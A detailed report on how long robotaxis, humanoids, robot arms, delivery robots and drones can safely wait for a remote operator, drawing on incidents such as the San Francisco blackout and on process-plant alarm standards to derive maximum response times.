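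Several of the letters describe what happens when the connection fails, which is a different problem from having no operator free. A car can detect a failed connection because messages stop arriving. But if the connection works and every operator is busy, a rule to pull over when the connection fails won't apply. Aurora's wording covers both cases. Anyone reviewing a fleet should ask about each separately, because a car that responds well to a lost signal may still sit in a lane waiting for an operator.

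Only Zoox's letter describes cutting the number of robotaxis in service when operators get too busy. The company says it watches operators' workload in real time and can also add staff or move work to another center.

#### When a stop counts as a minimal risk condition

Motional says that its car remains in a minimal risk condition if remote help cannot solve the problem. A car in that condition is not necessarily out of the way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has pushed for four years for the SAE standard to set minimum requirements for what qualifies. He would classify a system as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label.

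Rudin and colleagues accept that stopping in place is sometimes the safest choice, even if it holds up traffic. But a stop that is right for ten seconds can be wrong if it lasts ten minutes. A definition that describes only the stopped state, with no time limit, does not distinguish between these cases.

### Most of Waymo's requests end before anyone answers

Waymo told the senator that its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. The driving system keeps working on the problem after it sends a request, and it may send one even when it has high confidence that it could proceed. Some requests, such as checks on whether a car is empty or clean, have nothing to do with driving.

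This is a good fallback for the public and the company, since the vehicle hardly waits and the operator has little to do. But the statement is less informative about staffing than it looks, because the share of requests that vehicles resolve alone depends partly on how slowly operators respond. A vehicle that waits thirty seconds has more time to find a solution than one that gets an answer in five. The share also combines questions that the vehicle is allowed to settle itself with those that require an operator.

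Whether a Waymo car waits for an agent depends on the request. After detecting a collision, a car is supposed to pull over whether or not an agent confirms what happened. But a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent answers, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Requests that make a car wait matter far more for staffing than their share of all requests would suggest.

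Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles as of February 17, 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of vehicles in service per agent is presumably lower, since some of the 3,000 are charging, in for repair or parked. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, which averages about 2,400 an hour, or 34 an hour per agent.

Each of the 70 agents handles only the kinds of request they are certified for, and a specialized American team deals with collisions, police and towing. About half of the agents on duty are in the United States, so at most about 35 people can do the specialized team's work at any moment.

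### Milliseconds on the network, minutes in the queue

Senator Markey had asked each company for its average and worst-case queue wait. Most of the figures he got back were for network latency.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected latency figures from driverless vehicle companies. Typical one-way latency was 100 to 140 milliseconds at May Mobility, 200 at Nuro, and, at Waymo, 150 for agents in the United States and 250 for agents abroad. At Motional, messages took 300 milliseconds from the vehicle to the operator and 80 in the other direction. Worst-case latency was 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

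Latency matters more when an operator drives a car remotely than when the operator advises a stopped one. At 10 miles per hour, a car moves more than four feet in 300 milliseconds, so with that delay the operator steers using an image taken more than four feet back. If a stopped car waits two minutes for advice, a 300-millisecond round trip is 0.25% of the wait.

Waymo was the only company to give a figure for the whole exchange, including the agent's work. It said the average time from request to response was "a matter of seconds", but gave no worst case. If 999 requests took five seconds each and one took twenty minutes, the average would still be about six seconds. A quick response can also be wrong. An investigation found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on an agent's incorrect information.

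### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

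| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars start to meet dark signals, at first without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
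| 5:28 | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:32 | The city asks companies to keep vehicles away from a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo is blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless vehicles |

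The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At Grant Avenue, the city had in effect asked for an operator's order, and its dispatcher was still waiting for someone to act 21 minutes later.

The cars handled most dark traffic signals well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 that day. The company says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

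California counts a stop as a "stoppage event" if it lasts at least 120 seconds and the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96 percent, the car eventually drove on by itself, but staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. The 1,593 stops include some for ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the number of cars waiting for an operator. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, and many probably lasted longer, so together they kept vehicles stationary for at least 53 hours. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

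The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because city workers had more urgent work than filing reports. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them.

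Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that some experts initially suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection. Waymo's later account suggests that the queue was too long. Nearly all the stopped cars drove on, which is consistent with Waymo's account but doesn't prove that the network worked everywhere.

### How one stopped car creates more requests

A robotaxi waiting at a traffic light that is out obstructs the traffic behind it, including other robotaxis, which may then have to request help getting around it. Smith was struck that some robotaxis in the images from that Saturday were blocking others, and pointed out that an operator may have to free a particular car before the rest can move. If operators answer requests without considering which cars are blocking others, they could waste time on cars that still can't move.

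Stopped cars also create work by prompting riders and city dispatchers to call the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one rider tried for about three minutes to reach customer support from his stopped car, then gave up and walked. City dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes. If the employees who answer such calls or arrange towing also help vehicles, each call makes stopped cars wait longer, which can lead to more calls.

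Waits can grow quickly when requests arrive faster than a center can complete them. Suppose a center can complete 10 requests a minute and normally receives 8. If a blackout raises the number received to 12, the backlog grows by two a minute. After ten minutes, 20 requests are waiting and a new one waits two minutes.

Suppose that once waits reach two minutes, half of the waiting cars each block another robotaxi, which also asks for help. Every 100 original requests then lead to 50 more, those 50 lead to 25 more, and so on, for a total of about 200. The center receives up to 24 requests a minute and falls behind by up to 14 requests a minute.

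When the power returns, the original requests drop back to 8 a minute, but the extra ones still bring the total to 16, so the backlog keeps growing even though every traffic light works again. To stop that growth, the center has to take cars off the road, let some proceed without an answer, or bring in enough operators to get waits back under two minutes.

Nobody outside Waymo knows what share of its requests that evening came from blocked cars, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They show why a staffing level based on an ordinary day can fail suddenly. A small shortage of operators causes small delays until the wait passes a certain length, after which the delays create more work for the operators.

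### Was it the cars or the company?

Koopman told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems.

Waymo puts more weight on the unusual scale of the outage and on a cautious confirmation rule it adopted when its fleet was smaller. It told the California regulator that its cars had handled the vast majority of situations successfully and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules.

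The timeline favors Koopman on when to stop. Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged. The city's reports peaked after that, perhaps partly because people report a blocked street some time after it is blocked, but also because suspending rides does not remove cars from the road. The cars still had to find parking or drive back through the same dark intersections. If Waymo had suspended service earlier, they would have started those trips when fewer requests were waiting.

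Waymo's claim that the challenge was new is also only partly convincing. The city describes an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response. Power cuts are common in California, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that this "is not an edge case."

But Waymo is right that the confirmation rule was a large part of the problem, which better management could have only partly fixed. Suppose 800 cars are in a blacked-out area and each requests confirmation once every ten minutes. At 30 seconds each, those 80 requests a minute would keep 40 operators fully occupied with traffic lights in one city. A fleet that crossed dark intersections without requesting confirmation would need no operators for that task. Waymo has since changed its software to reduce such requests.

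### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. Police said nobody was injured.

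Most of the stopped cars in San Francisco could move again once somebody answered, but police in Wuhan said the vehicles there were unable to move. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account. The screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds and got out. The quick answer did not get the car moving, because the employee could only refund the fare and promise that someone was on the way.

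Apollo Go had not published the cause by September, a month after some of its cars returned to Wuhan's streets. A commentary on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection to Baidu's servers that triggered an instruction to stop in place, but the authorities have not confirmed this. The article also describes a mandatory national safety standard, whose draft was completed in June, that would require a driverless vehicle's onboard system to handle the situation whenever communication is unstable or remote help fails.

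## Humanoids, robot arms, delivery robots and drones: when stopping is not enough

A stopped robotaxi stays upright with its motors off, so the danger comes mainly from where it stands. Other robots need power to stay as they are. A humanoid needs it to balance, a drone needs it to stay in the air, and an arm may be holding something that will spill if the arm goes limp. These robots need a fallback that prevents a fall or spill before an operator has seen the help request.

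### What the record has to add

For these robots, the second-by-second record should also include what keeps the robot and its load from falling, what the robot is touching, and its remaining charge. Consider an example with invented times, in which a warehouse humanoid carrying a 10-kilogram box finds its aisle blocked and asks an operator which way to go.

| Time | What the robot does | What holds up the robot and the box |
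|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stops and sends the request | Leg and arm motors |
| 60 seconds | Still stands, with its arm motors getting warmer | Leg and arm motors |
| 75 seconds | Has put the box on the floor | Leg motors for the robot, the floor for the box |
| 90 seconds | Has sat down on the floor | The floor |
| 200 seconds | Receives an instruction and starts to get up | Leg motors for the robot, the floor for the box |
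| 220 seconds | Picks up the box and walks on | Leg and arm motors |

The response time is 200 seconds. For the first 90, the robot relies on its motors to stay upright. It then sits down, so a software fault or an empty battery can no longer make it fall, though a forklift may still run into it. A log of positions alone would not record this change, because the robot stays in the same spot throughout. After sitting, the robot needs another 20 seconds from the instruction before it can go back to work.

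### Why an emergency stop can topple a humanoid

A humanoid robot has to keep balancing while it stands still, just as people make small corrections at the ankles and hips without noticing. Many times a second, it measures its tilt and joint angles, computes a correction and applies it with its motors. If the motors lose power, the knees and ankles give way and the robot is on the floor in roughly a second.

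Factory safety rules assume that a machine without power is harmless. The usual emergency stop, called a category 0 stop, cuts the power immediately, and the machine brakes or coasts to rest and stays there. A category 1 stop cuts power to the motors only after the machine has come to rest. A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered even after the machine has stopped.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". At Siemens, they surrounded a Unitree G1, a widely used research humanoid, with conventional safety equipment, including an emergency stop button and a light curtain, which detects anyone who enters. Engineers can rate such equipment up to the moment the safety controller sends the stop signal. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, they can also rate the switches that then cut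 the power, which have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the software that keeps the G1 upright.

The researchers interrupted the G1's communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped safely every time, reaching a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The robot was also doing light work, moving a one-inch cube around a space of 3 by 1.5 meters.

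A humanoid with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can knock the robot over. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds from the moment the light curtain detects someone. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second, the speed the relevant standard prescribes for the calculation, covers nearly 1.8 meters, which is more than the depth of the work cell.

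Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid, whose safety controller was outside the robot. Digit fell when communication between them failed, so the safety controller had created a new danger. Later versions have a safety controller on board and a category 1 stop, which, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped safely.

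A category 1 stop still ends with the power off, so the robot must first reach a posture it can hold without its motors, or the stop will only delay its fall. Agility keeps its deployed humanoids behind physical barriers, which it hopes its fifth generation will not need.

### Standing, sitting or falling on purpose

Standing keeps a humanoid ready to move when the operator answers, but it uses charge and relies on the balancing software for the whole wait. Suppose a robot has 100 watt-hours left and draws 150 watts while standing. It can stand for 40 minutes, less if it must save charge to sit down or reach a charger. Staff at a busy operations center could let much of that time pass without noticing, because a standing robot shows no sign of trouble on a screen.

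Kneeling makes a fall less violent. A 60-kilogram robot releases about 410 joules if its center of mass drops by 70 centimeters, but only about 180 if it drops by 30. A robot that sits with its weight fully supported can switch its motors off, so the battery no longer limits how long it can wait. But it needs working joints and a clear patch of floor to sit down, and it must not do so in a doorway that people may need in a fire. Sitting is easier for four-legged robots, which can fold their legs and rest on their bellies.

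A robot that is running or already stumbling may have no time to sit. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes software that continuously estimates whether the robot can still stop safely. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses a similar estimate to choose between an upright stop and a controlled fall. In simulation, a G1 reached a stable stand from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states, but did not end up standing in the other 6,500 or so. The starting states included running and sharp turns, and came from motion-capture recordings unlike those used in training.

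*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses those remaining cases. One program monitors the G1 and detects an unavoidable fall about 0.4 seconds before impact. Another then takes over the joints and, in a sideways fall for example, turns the robot so that its torso and arms take the blow instead of its head. Like an airliner's collision-avoidance system, this fallback has to be on board.

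In more than 5,000 simulated falls, SafeFall reduced the peak contact force by 68.3 percent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. On the real robot, the headline result was a 22.1 percent reduction in impulse, the force added up over a short time, compared with a robot whose joints only resist movement. The same comparison in simulation showed an improvement of about 18 percent, so the hardware did at least as well as the simulation. For a company whose robots already stiffen their joints when they fall, 22 percent is the better estimate of what the method would add.

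False alarms matter too, because they make a stable robot drop to the floor. SafeFall wrongly classified 0.06 percent of stable states as falls. It checks 50 times a second, so the same error rate during ordinary walking would mean about 108 false alarms an hour. The true rate is probably far lower, since the test states came from robots that the researchers had tripped, pushed or otherwise disturbed, and the real G1 gave no false alarms in controlled push tests. But someone would have to measure the rate over long shifts before relying on the system near people.

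Cutting a humanoid's power makes it go limp, which seems to be the worst way to fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several strategies and found that going limp led to the highest accelerations and joint forces. Padding reduces the damage. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), an unprotected PM01 humanoid had cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors after one or two hard falls, while a padded one got through more than thirty in a row without visible damage.

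These fall experiments are mainly about damage to the robot. A fall that leaves a 30-kilogram robot's cameras intact can still injure a child next to it, so a controlled fall should be the last fallback, used only when the robot can no longer stand or sit.

### A standard that is still a draft

No finished international standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing one, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028.

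The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover humanoids in homes or on sidewalks. It also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, or dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications.

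A manager who has to set a response time before 2028 therefore can't take a safe waiting posture from a published standard. The manufacturer has to supply evidence for each posture, including how long the robot can hold it and what happens if the balancing software fails during that time.

### Arms and what they are holding

Cutting the power works best for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. Many such arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the current stops, locking the joints and holding the arm in place. The arm can then wait hours for an operator, as long as it isn't holding anything important.

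The gripper may behave differently from the arm. A screw-driven gripper usually stays closed without power, but a suction gripper may drop its load soon after the pump stops, unless a valve or reservoir keeps the vacuum. Whoever records the fallback should therefore test the arm and gripper together, with the heaviest load and the power off. Even in the Siemens cell, Ding and colleagues warn that interrupting the robot during handling may leave the state of the workpiece uncertain.

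An arm can also cause harm while holding its load securely. Suppose a kitchen robot stops with a pan of oil over a lit burner because it can't tell whether the food is done. The oil keeps getting hotter, so the robot has a few minutes to act. A sensible fallback would be to turn off the burner or move the pan to a cold surface before asking a human. If the robot is already holding the pan in the air, it also has to find somewhere to put it down.

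A robot in contact with a person has even less time to wait for help. If a care robot freezes while helping someone out of a chair, the person is left half standing. If it lets go, the person may fall. Locking the brakes can trap an arm or hand, and cutting the power can drop the robot's arm on whoever is underneath. Slowly lowering the person back into the chair is better than any of these, but the robot has to do it without advice. It therefore should not start helping someone up unless it can finish or reverse the movement alone.

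The choice is harder for home robots. Their joints often give way when pushed, which makes collisions gentler, but without a brake, such joints also give way under gravity when the power goes off.

### Help by appointment at home

1X, a California company, sells a home humanoid, NEO, that comes with human help as part of the product. The NESS (2025), a skeptics' organization, quotes the company's website as saying owners can "schedule a 1X Expert" for any chore the robot doesn't know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* says the operators wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot during periods the user has scheduled.

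An appointment with an operator works for a chore that hasn't started. If NEO has never loaded a dishwasher, the dishes can stay in the sink until the appointment, and the operator's time is easy to plan. An appointment doesn't help when a chore goes wrong halfway through. iFixit lists NEO's weight as 66 pounds and its carrying capacity as 55 pounds, so if a fully loaded robot gets into trouble on a staircase, anyone below it has about 120 pounds above them.

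1X describes scheduled help but doesn't say what NEO does if it needs an operator unexpectedly and none is free. A buyer or regulator should ask whether the robot puts down its load, where it goes, whether it sits or stands, and how long its battery lasts in that position. Until the company answers, the safe assumption is that no operator will help before the next appointment.

### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

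A wheeled delivery robot doesn't fall over when it stops, and on a wide sidewalk it can usually wait a long time. On a narrow sidewalk, it may immediately force a wheelchair user into the road. Bystanders sometimes shorten the wait. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed stuck robots free.

That is harder with a heavy robot. The latest delivery robot from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, weighs just under 100 kilograms and can travel at 15 kilometers per hour (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). Two adults might roll it aside if its wheels turn freely, but few people could lift it over a curb.

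#### The Seoul figures

Baemin announced on December 2, 2026, that its delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human help. The widely repeated figure has no published study behind it, and it is often given as a share of journeys instead. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reported the announcement and makes this error in its headline. The company also said that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, and that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level.

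The share of distance driven by operators is a poor measure of how often robots need help. Suppose robots make 100 deliveries of 2 kilometers each. They travel 200 kilometers, and 0.8 percent of that is 1.6 kilometers. If an operator takes over for 16 meters at a time, that is enough for 100 interventions, or one per delivery. The statistic also leaves out waiting, because a robot covers no distance while it stands still.

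The improvement in the staffing ratio is more informative because Lee gives a reason for it. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the monitoring system gives them a task only when a robot needs intervention. This is safe to the extent that the robots can wait, and the company did not say how long they wait or where. The fleet has only a little more than 20 robots, so the ratio may reflect one person looking after one neighborhood.

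Some delivery services also have helpers whom a remote staffing ratio doesn't count. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork in which researchers found human field operators quietly following supposedly autonomous robots along their routes. When someone is ten steps behind the robot, the remote operator can be very slow to respond. If the company later withdraws the follower and keeps the ratio, the robot loses that nearby help with no change to its software.

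#### In a crosswalk

A stop that would be harmless elsewhere can be urgent in a crosswalk. Suppose a robot needs 12.5 seconds to cross a 15-meter road at 1.2 meters per second, and it stops halfway, 10 seconds before traffic gets a green light. Its time to harm is then about 10 seconds, unless drivers notice it, so an operator who answers after 30 seconds is too late. The robot should therefore ask its question at the curb and enter the road only if it expects to reach the other side, or come back, without an answer.

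#### On the rails in Miami

The robot stranded on a rail crossing at the start of this report has a real counterpart. At around 8 p.m. on January 15, 2026, a Brightline passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot operated by Coco Robotics. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said in Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) that the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes and that an Uber Eats delivery worker had already called the company to report its location.

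Other sources confirm the main facts. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the NTSB about the collision and noted that nobody had reported injuries. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) records Coco's explanation that the robot had a "rare hardware failure" and was not making a delivery. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) places a very similar collision in Fort Lauderdale on the Friday. This is probably a mistaken account of the same event, but it could be a second collision.

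OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) notes that human "safety pilots" monitor the robots. Monitoring may not have helped here, because an operator can't drive a robot whose hardware has failed. The operator would have needed to alert someone else, such as a railroad dispatcher who could stop the train or a person nearby who could drag the robot clear. If Dapelo's estimate is right, there were 15 minutes to do so. A response-time limit for a robot on railroad tracks has to include the time it takes to reach that person and for them to act, even if an operator opens the request within five seconds.

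### Hospital robots that wait indoors

A hospital delivery robot waiting at a ward door has almost none of these problems. It stands on wheels, indoors, among trained staff, and it mostly needs someone to load or unload it. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* gives an idea of how long that takes. Its simulation used two robots, assumed times for the human work, and replayed 33,079 transport requests recorded at the University Medical Center Freiburg.

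Under the paper's main dispatch rule, a robot waited an average of 6.3 minutes for a worker to arrive after each call. Across all the rules, the average ranged from 3.7 to 7.9 minutes. A cart beside a wall can wait that long without endangering anyone around it, whereas a robotaxi blocking a lane would be a serious nuisance. The cart's battery is also unlikely to run out during the wait, because a robot in the model goes to recharge when a quarter of its charge is left, enough for 40 minutes of activity.

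A delivery robot that stops to wait uses up the time allowed for its cargo. In the simulation, a laboratory specimen must arrive within 25 minutes of the request. A robot that waits 6.3 minutes to be loaded and another 6.3 to be unloaded spends half of that time standing still. When the hospital's mobile transporters had to load the robots, more than half of the robot missions under the main rule arrived late, compared with about 5 percent of all requests.

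A rule that sent robots out only when idle workers could serve them reduced the robots' total waiting time from 36 to 15.5 minutes a day. But the average wait per call barely changed, at 6.2 minutes, because the reduction came mainly from the robots making fewer calls. A hospital that looked only at the daily total could therefore overestimate how much the rule shortened its specimens' waits.

### Drones

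A drone with rotors uses power to hover, so it can wait in the air only until its power runs out. If it loses contact with its operator, it can hover in case the connection returns, fly back to its base, or land where it is. On many drones, the operator can choose among these in advance. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, but it can circle while it waits.

Hovering uses up the charge the drone needs to get home. Suppose it has enough for 10 more minutes in the air, is 4 kilometers from base, flies at 10 meters per second, and uses about the same power flying as hovering. The return takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If it keeps a minute in reserve for landing, it can hover for 2 minutes and 20 seconds. After that it can stay in the air for several more minutes, but it can no longer get home with the full minute in reserve.

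Wind can remove even that short wait. A headwind of about 2.6 meters per second, a light breeze, makes the return take 9 minutes and leaves no time to hover. At 5 meters per second the flight home would take more than 13 minutes, so the drone has to land somewhere else. A fixed rule such as "hover for two minutes, then return" is therefore safe only on some days. The drone should recalculate the latest time it can leave as it waits.

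Landing at once avoids the battery limit but is safe only over a suitable spot, such as an empty field rather than a highway or a lake. A drone without a working camera may be unable to tell them apart. Returning also requires a route that clears buildings and other aircraft.

A drone that returns to base only when it loses the signal has the same weakness as a robotaxi whose fallback depends on signal loss. If the link works but every operator is busy, the drone keeps hovering until its low-battery rule takes over, and by then it may have too little charge to reach its base.

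### How long each fallback lasts

These durations are starting points for measuring a particular robot in a particular place. "Assumed" marks a judgment or an invented example.

| Robot | Fallback | What ends the safe period | Rough duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that loses power | Falls | Impact | About 1 second | Assumed |
| Humanoid in an unavoidable fall | Protects its head and hands | Impact | 0.4 seconds from detection | Simulated by Meng and colleagues |
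| Humanoid that stops while walking | Stands and balances, after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to come to rest | Low battery, a software fault or a push | Tens of minutes | Time to come to rest measured by Ding and colleagues; standing time assumed |
| Humanoid or four-legged robot on the floor | Sits or lies with its motors off | Someone needs the space | Hours | Assumed |
| Fixed arm with an empty gripper | Locks its brakes | Delay to other work | Hours | Assumed |
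| Arm with a suction gripper and no power | Locks its brakes | The load drops | Seconds to minutes | Assumed |
| Arm with a pan over a lit burner | Holds still | Overheating oil | A few minutes | Assumed |
| Care robot supporting a person | Holds still | The person tires or falls | Seconds | Assumed |
| Delivery robot on a wide sidewalk | Stays put | Obstruction or spoiled food | Tens of minutes | Assumed |
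| Delivery robot in a crosswalk | Stays put | Traffic gets a green light | About 10 seconds | Assumed |
| Delivery robot on rails | Stays put | The next train | About 15 minutes in Miami | Estimated by a witness |
| Hospital robot with a specimen | Waits at the door | The delivery deadline | Up to 25 minutes, including travel | Assumed in the simulation |
| Drone 4 kilometers from base | Hovers, then returns | Too little charge to get home | 2 minutes 20 seconds in still air | Calculated from assumed values |

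## Turning the fallback into a maximum response time

If a fallback lasts three minutes, the operator has to open the request, understand the scene and choose an instruction, and the robot has to act on it, all within those three minutes to prevent the harm. The longest acceptable queue wait is therefore three minutes minus the time these steps take and a margin for error.

### The subtraction

1. List every way in which the fallback could end in harm, including harm to people who have nothing to do with the robot.
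2. Estimate the time to harm for each, counting from the help request, and take the shortest.
3. Subtract the time an operator needs to understand the scene and decide.
4. Subtract the time the instruction needs to take effect.
5. Subtract a margin for errors in the estimates.

Suppose a warehouse humanoid stops in an aisle while holding a box. Its arm motors will overheat and let the box fall in 4 minutes, a forklift is due in 6, and the robot's battery will last 40. The time to harm is the shortest of these, 4 minutes. If the operator needs 20 seconds to decide, the robot needs 10 seconds to respond, and the planner keeps a margin of 60 seconds, the request can wait 150 seconds in the queue. Adding the operator's 20 seconds and the robot's 10 gives a maximum response time of 3 minutes.

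The deadline is the last moment at which the robot can start moving and still get clear. The robot on the rail crossing had three minutes until the train came. If it needed 20 seconds to roll off the rails, it had to start moving within 2 minutes 40 seconds. Its operator needed a minute from opening the request to getting the robot moving, so with a 30-second margin the request could have waited at most 70 seconds, but it waited 120.

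If the result is negative, hiring more operators won't help, because even one who opened the request instantly would leave too little margin or miss the deadline. The robot has to ask earlier or do something safer while it waits.

### How process plants set the deadline

Chemical plants and refineries face the same problem whenever an alarm sounds in the control room. ISA-18.2, a standard for managing such alarms, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). IEC 61511, a standard for the plants' safety systems, defines the time available, called the process safety time, as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not work. A note in *Process Safety Time*, a definition from the engineering users' association EEMUA, adds that the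 safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the process safety time with a simple division:

process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

They applied it to a xylene recovery unit and checked the results with a simulation of the plant. One alarm sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the compressor's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 10°C a minute, a rate chosen here for illustration, the process safety time would be four minutes.

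Four minutes would be far too short by industry guidance. Akintoye and Harrow cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for a plant operator to respond to a safety alarm. All three scenarios they simulated (a hot compressor, excess pressure and a falling liquid level) left much less time than that, so they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective safeguard.

In the standard's definition, time is measured from the failure, whereas in the division it is measured from the alarm. Any time between the two passes before the plant operator could know about the problem. A robot that is slow to detect its own confusion likewise leaves less time for a human to respond, so a planner who estimates time to harm from the moment things went wrong has to subtract the detection delay.

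Consultants use a less demanding minimum. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, allows the plant operator at most half of the process safety time to diagnose the fault, correct it and get out of harm's way. Bridges also wants this allowance to exceed 5 minutes if the work can be done from the control room, and 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. A fault that becomes dangerous in less than 10 minutes therefore fails his test even if the operator can correct it from the control room.

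Operators can respond incorrectly even when they have enough time. Bridges asks for enough practice to keep the chance of failure below one in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator, has a class of alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten, and treats any alarm meant to reduce it further as a full safety system. If a fleet sent 20 requests a day and each failed response caused a collision, one failure in ten would mean two collisions a day, even if every operator answered on time.

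Plants also don't count an alarm as a separate safeguard if it depends on the control system whose failure it is supposed to detect. Most help requests have this weakness, because the same software that misinterprets the scene also controls whether a request is sent.

### The car that stops itself

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand" to the person in the driver's seat and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

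Those 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond, not a measure of how long drivers need or when a crash would happen. A separate provision protects a driver who is asleep. For events known in advance, such as the end of a highway journey, the car must issue its demand early enough to reach a standstill before the event even if nobody responds.

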